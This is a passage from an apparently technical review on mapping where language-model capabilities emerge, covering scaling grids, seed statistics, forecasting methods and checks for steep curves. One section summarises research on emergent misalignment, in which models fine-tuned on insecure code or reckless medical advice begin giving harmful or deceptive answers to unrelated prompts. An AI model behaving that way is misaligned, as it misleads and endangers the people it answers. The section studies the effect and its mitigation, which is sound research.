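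The researchers also found a threshold in pretraining data. They varied the share of simple problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these made up none or 0.1% of the data, later reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve harder problems in that context. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. The threshold lies somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, but the test doesn't show how sharp it is. Two pretrained models can therefore both fail at the harder problems when reinforcement learning could teach only one of them to solve them.

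Results from agent tasks are less conclusive. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model did better with two attempts after reinforcement learning than with 16 before it, and presents this as evidence of new ability. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the original model often needed far more than 16 attempts to match the trained one.

### Discovery and sharpening at a trillion parameters

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with 1 trillion parameters, without any human-written solutions. During training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which the model becomes able to solve more problems, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it solves them more reliably.

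These are stages of a training run, and both curves changed gradually, so the result doesn't establish a phase boundary. The early rise may also be partly elicitation, because a pretrained model rarely writes out its reasoning step by step, and learning to do so could make existing knowledge usable. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking dormant abilities, and think that reinforcement learning cannot supply a mathematical concept missing from pretraining.

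The researchers gave a 104-billion-parameter model the same kind of training. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it reached 72% after 5,200 steps, while the larger model reached 89% after 3,600. However, the smaller model reached 86% when they instead fine-tuned it on solutions found by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Much of the gap therefore came from the smaller model's difficulty in discovering solutions on its own rather than from a limit on what it could learn. Its position on a phase diagram would depend on which method the developer used.

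### When narrow harmful training spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as code with security holes, starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this effect in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a friend, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The order parameter is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

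Only two models had a significant gap with both seeds tested. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, had gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B had gaps of 1.0 and 1.2. Three others had a significant gap with only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, but one of the three inconsistent models was the pretrained-only version of DeepSeek-V3.1, so size alone does not guarantee the effect.

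The change also looked sharp during training. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 steps and then widened quickly. By step 8, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. Across the affected runs, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, and the models had learned 93% of the task on average by then. Stopping early could therefore keep most of the skill without the misalignment. But a checkpoint counted as safe if its gap was not statistically significant, so misalignment may have been growing slowly before the test could detect it.

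In 2025, Arnold and Lörch separated the behavioural change into several parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A method that compares whole output distributions could therefore show a sharp peak that has little to do with alignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a smoother pattern, mainly in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. In most cases, misalignment grew logarithmically as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. The two findings could be compatible. On a logarithmic curve, halving a small loss adds as much misalignment as halving a large one, so misalignment can keep growing after the task score has almost stopped improving. Plotted beside that score, the growth in misalignment would look like a late jump.

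The boundary moves with the training data and the learning rate. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. This may be partly because the test includes questions about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training. With GPT-4o and insecure code, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varied the share of incorrect fine-tuning examples and found that GPT-4o became markedly less safe when 10% were incorrect.

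A single alignment score can also miss part of the change. Of the 15 cases in which Schreiber and Goldstein found general misalignment or a loss of truthfulness, only five had both. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same type. Each behaviour may have its own boundary.

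## How to design and check a capability map

A map should start with one narrow task, because each behaviour can have its own boundary and a broad benchmark blurs them together. An invented task is the easiest to control. In the OLMo experiments, for example, each of 100 made-up symbols stands for a hidden number, and the model has to give the symbol for the last two digits of a sum. Each answer is a single token, so answer length can't steepen the curve, and a random guess is right only 1% of the time.

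The axes in this example are model size and task frequency. For each run, the researcher measures accuracy on pairs of symbols that were not in the training data, and the log-likelihood of the right answer, a continuous metric. The map shows the probability of success at each point.

Researchers need to decide before the first run what accuracy counts as success, whether a run must still have that accuracy at the end of training, and how many seeds must succeed for a point to be in the solved phase. If they decide after seeing the results, they can place the boundary almost anywhere within the rise in performance.

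### What a grid costs

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, or 120N² at 20 tokens per parameter. Compute therefore grows with the square of model size, and the largest models use nearly all of it.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations per run | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 400 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.01% |
| 60 million | 1.2 billion | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1% |
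| 200 million | 4 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 91% |

One run at each size makes a column of the map and takes about 5.3 × 10²⁰ operations. Six task frequencies with ten seeds each bring the total to 300 runs and 3.2 × 10²² operations, about 5% of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives training times equivalent to about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, the 300 runs need roughly 93,000 processor-hours, or two months on 64 processors.

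This estimate leaves out the compute needed to find good training settings for each size. Gadre and colleagues trained 435 models with up to about 500 million parameters just to find such settings. By contrast, going from 10 seeds to 100 at the three smallest sizes would add only 9% to the total compute.

Because the token ratio is fixed, larger models also train on more text. If one example occurs in every 10,000 tokens, the smallest models train on 40,000 examples and the largest on 4 million. An apparent threshold in model size could therefore be a threshold in the number of examples.

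Training every size on 40 billion tokens would separate the effects of model size and data for 31% more compute, since the largest models already use that many tokens. The smallest models would then get 2,000 tokens per parameter, which might put them in a different regime. Running both versions of the grid takes only 40% more compute than the original, because they share the 2-billion-parameter runs. The researcher can then vary model size or the amount of data while holding the other fixed. Gadre and colleagues varied the ratio from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter to separate the two effects on loss.

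### Placing runs near the boundary

Most points on a regular grid lie well inside one phase, where another run adds little information. Materials scientists have the same problem, since each point on their diagrams may require making a new sample. Terayama, Tamura and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Construction Method for Phase Diagrams Using Uncertainty Sampling*, proposed choosing the points one at a time:

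1. Measure a few points at random.
2. Use them to estimate the probability of each phase at every other point.
3. Measure the point where the most likely phase has the lowest probability.
4. Update the estimates and repeat.

The chosen points cluster along the boundaries. On the ordinary phase diagram of water, this method needed 40 points to reach an accuracy that random choice reached with 110. On water's more complicated high-pressure diagram, it needed 62 instead of 307. It also found every high-pressure phase within 30 points, while random choice took more than 200 because one kind of ice occupies a very small region. *Efficient Phase Diagram Sampling by Active Learning* (2018) reports a similar saving, using about 20% of the points in a full grid. *Active Learning for Discovering Complex Phase Diagrams with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a method that instead picks the point whose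 result would most change the whole diagram.

These methods don't transfer directly to language models, because different seeds can put the same point in different phases. Compute per run also varies far more. In the example grid, a run at the largest size takes 10,000 times as much compute as one at the smallest.

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing between runs with different costs. It estimates how much each possible run would reduce the uncertainty about large models, then divides this by the run's cost to the power 0.4. A run that costs 10,000 times as much as another must therefore reduce uncertainty about 40 times as much to score equally well. The method often came close to the accuracy of a full set of experiments with about 10% of the compute. However, it was designed for smooth scaling laws, and finding a boundary may take more runs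 because the boundary can lie between any two tested points.

A two-stage plan would reduce the compute needed for the example grid. The researcher first trains the four smaller sizes at all six frequencies, which takes 9% of the original compute, and uses the results to predict where the boundary lies at 2 billion parameters. In the second stage, the researcher trains models of that size, with ten seeds at each of the three frequencies nearest the prediction and two at each of the others. The total is about 2.0 × 10²² operations, 64% of the original compute. Writing the prediction down before the second stage makes the large runs a real test of it. The runs far from the boundary can reveal surprises such as the dip in success that Zhao and colleagues found when they widened their counting networks.

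### How many seeds a boundary needs

If 3 of 10 seeds succeed at some point, the best estimate of the success probability is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The limits come from Wilson's formula,

(q + z²/2n ± z·√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where q is the observed share of successes, n the number of seeds and z = 1.96.

| Successes | 95% interval for the success probability |
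|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 15 of 50 | 19% to 44% |
| 60 of 200 | 24% to 37% |

Ten seeds per point are therefore enough to detect only large differences between neighbouring points. If two points had the same success probability and produced ten successes between them, a split of 3 and 7 or more uneven would occur about 18% of the time, and a split of 2 and 8 or more uneven about 2% of the time.

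With ten seeds, these intervals exclude a success probability of one half only if at least nine runs succeed or at most one does. A researcher can therefore mark points with nine or more successes as solved, mark points with one or none as unsolved, and leave the rest undecided until they train more seeds.

A fit to the whole grid locates the boundary more precisely than any single point, because it uses all 300 runs. The simplest choice is

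ln(q/(1 − q)) = b₀ + b₁ ln N + b₂ ln f,

where q is now the success probability, N the parameter count and f the task frequency. The boundary at q = ½ is a straight line on logarithmic axes, along which f is proportional to N^(−b₁/b₂). At a fixed size, success rises from 10% to 90% as the frequency grows by a factor of 81^(1/b₂). If b₂ is 4, that is a threefold increase. The formula assumes that success never falls as size or frequency rises, so the researcher should also compare it with the raw counts at each point.

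### Testing for two peaks and for a break

Hartigan's dip test can check whether the runs fall into two separate groups, which success counts don't show. It plots the share of runs that score at or below each value, finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve comes closest, and reports the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large in a sample of the same size from a flat distribution.

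Ten seeds are usually too few for the test. If the success probability is 10%, there is a 35% chance that no run succeeds, so the second group doesn't appear. Zhao and colleagues used 80 seeds. In the example grid, 80 runs at 200 million parameters use less compute than one run at 2 billion, so the test is practical at a point near the boundary for small models. The scores should be log-likelihoods, to rule out an effect of the scoring rule.

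Some runs may still fail while others succeed, even at the most favourable setting of the control parameter. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, some random seeds produced models that learned the wrong rule even when the data mixture favoured the correct one as strongly as possible. A map of such a capability would have a boundary where success first becomes possible, but it might have no region where every run succeeds.

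To look for a break, the researcher can fit the log-likelihood with both a smooth curve and one that has a jump or a kink. The second will always fit at least as well if it includes the first as a special case, so the comparison needs a penalty for extra constants. A common measure is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of points, S the sum of squared errors and k the number of fitted constants. Lower values are better.

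Five model sizes are too few to test for a sharp break, because a broken line has four constants (two slopes, a height and the position of the break) and can pass close to almost any five points. Training models of one small size at closely spaced task frequencies gives a fairer test. Even that gives only an upper limit on the width of the transition, set by the spacing of the points.

### Does the boundary steepen with size?

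In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo a prime p to check whether grokking behaves like a true transition or a crossover as the system grows. They increased p and kept the network fixed rather than using parameter count as the measure of size, because a wider or deeper network is a different system, not just a larger one. In the symbol example, this would mean repeating the frequency sweep with 50, 100, 200 and 400 symbols.

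Their control parameter is the share of all possible sums in the training data. Their order parameter m measures how strongly the network's internal activity concentrates in its five main directions. A first sweep covered 13 primes and 10 training shares, and a second covered six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced shares, with 50 seeds at every point. For each prime they calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

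where the brackets are averages over seeds. If there is a transition, the curves of U for different primes should cross at about the same training share. They crossed near 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.42 in the second.

Bi and colleagues then looked at how much m varied between seeds. As p increases, the peak in this variation should level off near a crossover but keep growing near a transition. A growing curve had a lower AIC than a levelling-off curve, by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. These differences correspond to likelihood ratios of about 300 to 1 and 4,400 to 1 in its favour. However, the team tried only one levelling-off curve, and another might have fit better. The evidence on whether the transition is first-order or second-order was contradictory.

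The study is useful for other maps mainly because it specifies which results would have counted against a transition: curves that didn't steepen, crossings that drifted with size, or variation that levelled off.

A boundary can seem steeper just because it has moved towards zero. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) describes a transition whose steepness grows as N^α with network size N while its position shrinks towards zero as N^(−β). The transition sharpens relative to its position only because α is larger than β. If larger models learn a task at a tenth of the frequency, but frequency must still triple to raise success from 10% to 90%, the curve is ten times as steep on a linear axis, although its relative width is the same. The width of a boundary in task frequency should therefore be given as a ratio, like the factor 81^(1/b₂)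 above.

### Scoring models that almost always fail

Small models often score zero, which leaves nothing to fit. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept sampling answers to a question until r were correct. If this took K attempts, the score was r/K. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, they could measure success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

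They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and fitted the success rate P with

P = exp(−c·N^(−α)),

where N is the parameter count and c and α are constants. This is the same curve as in the mirage argument, and it makes log(−log P) a straight line against log N. They fitted it to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. One version used the average score on a test. The other fitted each question separately and used the loss on a reference answer for questions that small models never got right.

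| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie: naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

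Hu and colleagues emphasise their forecast error of 0.05%, but it is the best of four results and probably partly luck. The forecasts extend only to a model 1.6 times as large as the largest one used to fit them, and all the success rates are below 6%. The results show that improvement is measurable and fairly regular long before a normal test detects it, but they don't cover the steep rise of any ability.

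On five of eight unusual in-context learning tasks, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of reasoning steps can't cause this if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits the chain's success. Two competing mechanisms could produce it if the one that improves faster with size starts out weaker. The team successfully fitted a curve based on this explanation but did not look for the mechanisms inside the models. This faster growth is the worrying case for forecasting, because extrapolating from small models would underestimate the success of larger ones.

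The method works only where guessing almost never succeeds, so in the example with symbols it can't measure anything below the 1% guessing rate. The score r/K is also too high on average when r is small. With r = 1, a true success rate of 1% gives an average score of about 4.7%. For r of at least 2, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias. Hu and colleagues used an r of 1 or 2 to save time, though they scored all their models in the same way. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the sampling needed by using 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict how many problems a model would solve with up to 1,000 attempts at each.

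### Giving small models part of the answer

Another approach is to make the test easier by a controlled amount, much as forecasts by fine-tuning bring a threshold within reach of smaller models. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the model part of a worked solution, or combine its predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They then fit accuracy with an S-shaped curve in

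β₁C + β₂H + β₃,

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H the amount of help and the βs are constants. More help has the same effect as more compute, so each amount of help shifts the curve towards smaller models by a fixed distance. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The main experiment used Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Without hints, the models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the method forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and by 12 when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² operations.

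This extrapolation covers a thousandfold increase in compute, far more than Hu's, and passes through the start of the rise. Across all the model families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary scaling laws. Van Adrichem and colleagues also plot contours of equal accuracy against compute and help, and the contours are roughly parallel. The method assumes that help can substitute for scale. If larger models solved problems by a mechanism that the hints make unnecessary, we could not tell from small models' hinted results when that mechanism appears.

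### How often forecasts fail

A forecast that works on one benchmark may not work on another. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in Gadre's study. As pretraining loss fell, performance followed a simple, predictable trend on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

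The choice of tasks affects this figure. Gadre and colleagues found only 17 tasks on which a model of about 154 million parameters could beat chance by 10 points. They predicted the average error on those tasks to within one percentage point for a model that took 20 times as much compute. Averages are easier to predict than single tasks, and tasks that small models can already do are easier to predict than those they can't. A capability map mostly concerns single tasks near chance, where forecasts are hardest.

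Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in method could change the trend. They compared two studies that shared ten tasks and some of the same training texts, and three of the tasks showed different trends in the two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a reading task. A map should therefore list its prompts, answer options and test text, because changing any of them may move or remove its boundary.

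Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks follows a simple power law, for models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to extend accuracy curves without assuming a formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. Even when the average error is low, predictions can be far off for the few tasks where accuracy changes suddenly.

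A forecast's reliability also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeated its GSM8K forecasts with fewer and fewer large models, and found that the fitted constants were stable only if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. In the example grid, a 2-billion-parameter model uses about a hundredth of the compute of a 20-billion-parameter model at the same token ratio.

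### The order in which skills appear

The order of boundaries may be easier to predict than their positions. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from several open families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks (such as copying, making plurals and naming capital cities) and 38 tasks that combine simple ones (such as translating a word and then reversing its letters). For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint that scored above 80% on each task.

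Tasks appeared in a similar order across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. A combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three.

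The agreement depends on how the threshold is defined. The average correlation was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, but it fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues set the threshold as a fraction of each model's own best score. A weak model can reach half of its best score while getting most answers wrong, so a map that compares models of different sizes should use the same accuracy threshold for all of them.

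Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training without using that task's test scores. They recorded the model's internal activity on each task, found the tasks with the most similar activity, and averaged their learning curves. The predictions had an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The method uses the other tasks' scores from the same point in training, so it doesn't forecast later scores. To record the activity, it also needs examples that the model already answers correctly. It could fill in gaps on a map, but it can't yet predict a skill that no model has.

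A stable order would still help researchers draw maps. If two skills appear in the same order in every model, their boundaries don't cross in the region those models cover. A researcher could then place a new task between two tasks with known boundaries and concentrate runs between those boundaries. The training data varied between model families but always came from broad corpora, so an unusual mixture could change the order.

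### Checks for a steep curve

A researcher should rule out simpler explanations before calling a steep rise a phase boundary. Most of these checks take little compute because they reuse existing models or need only small ones.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Rescore the same answers by log-likelihood and vary the answer length | Log-likelihood improves steadily, and the threshold moves with answer length |
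| A test too coarse to measure small models | Sample until success, or give hints | Small models have low but steadily rising success rates |
| Shifts among the wrong options | Track the right answer's log-likelihood without rescaling it to the listed options | The jump disappears |
| Easy and hard questions with opposite trends | Plot groups of questions separately | The groups change at different sizes or in opposite directions |
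| A lucky or unlucky seed | Train at least ten seeds on each side of the rise | Both sides have successes and failures |
| A gap between model sizes | Train sizes in between | The new models fall on a gradual curve |
| More data for larger models | Train all sizes on the same number of tokens | The threshold moves or disappears |
| Poor training settings for some sizes | Tune the learning rate separately at each size | Models that failed now succeed |
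| Training that stopped too early | Continue several failed runs for much longer | They succeed later |
| An ability that the prompt fails to bring out | Fine-tune briefly on a few examples | Models below the threshold can suddenly do the task |
| A change in how the tokeniser splits the input, as Arnold and colleagues suspected at the number 2021 | Use a different tokeniser or rewrite the input | The jump moves with the token boundary |
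| A crossover | Repeat the sweep with larger versions of the task | The relative width of the rise stops shrinking |
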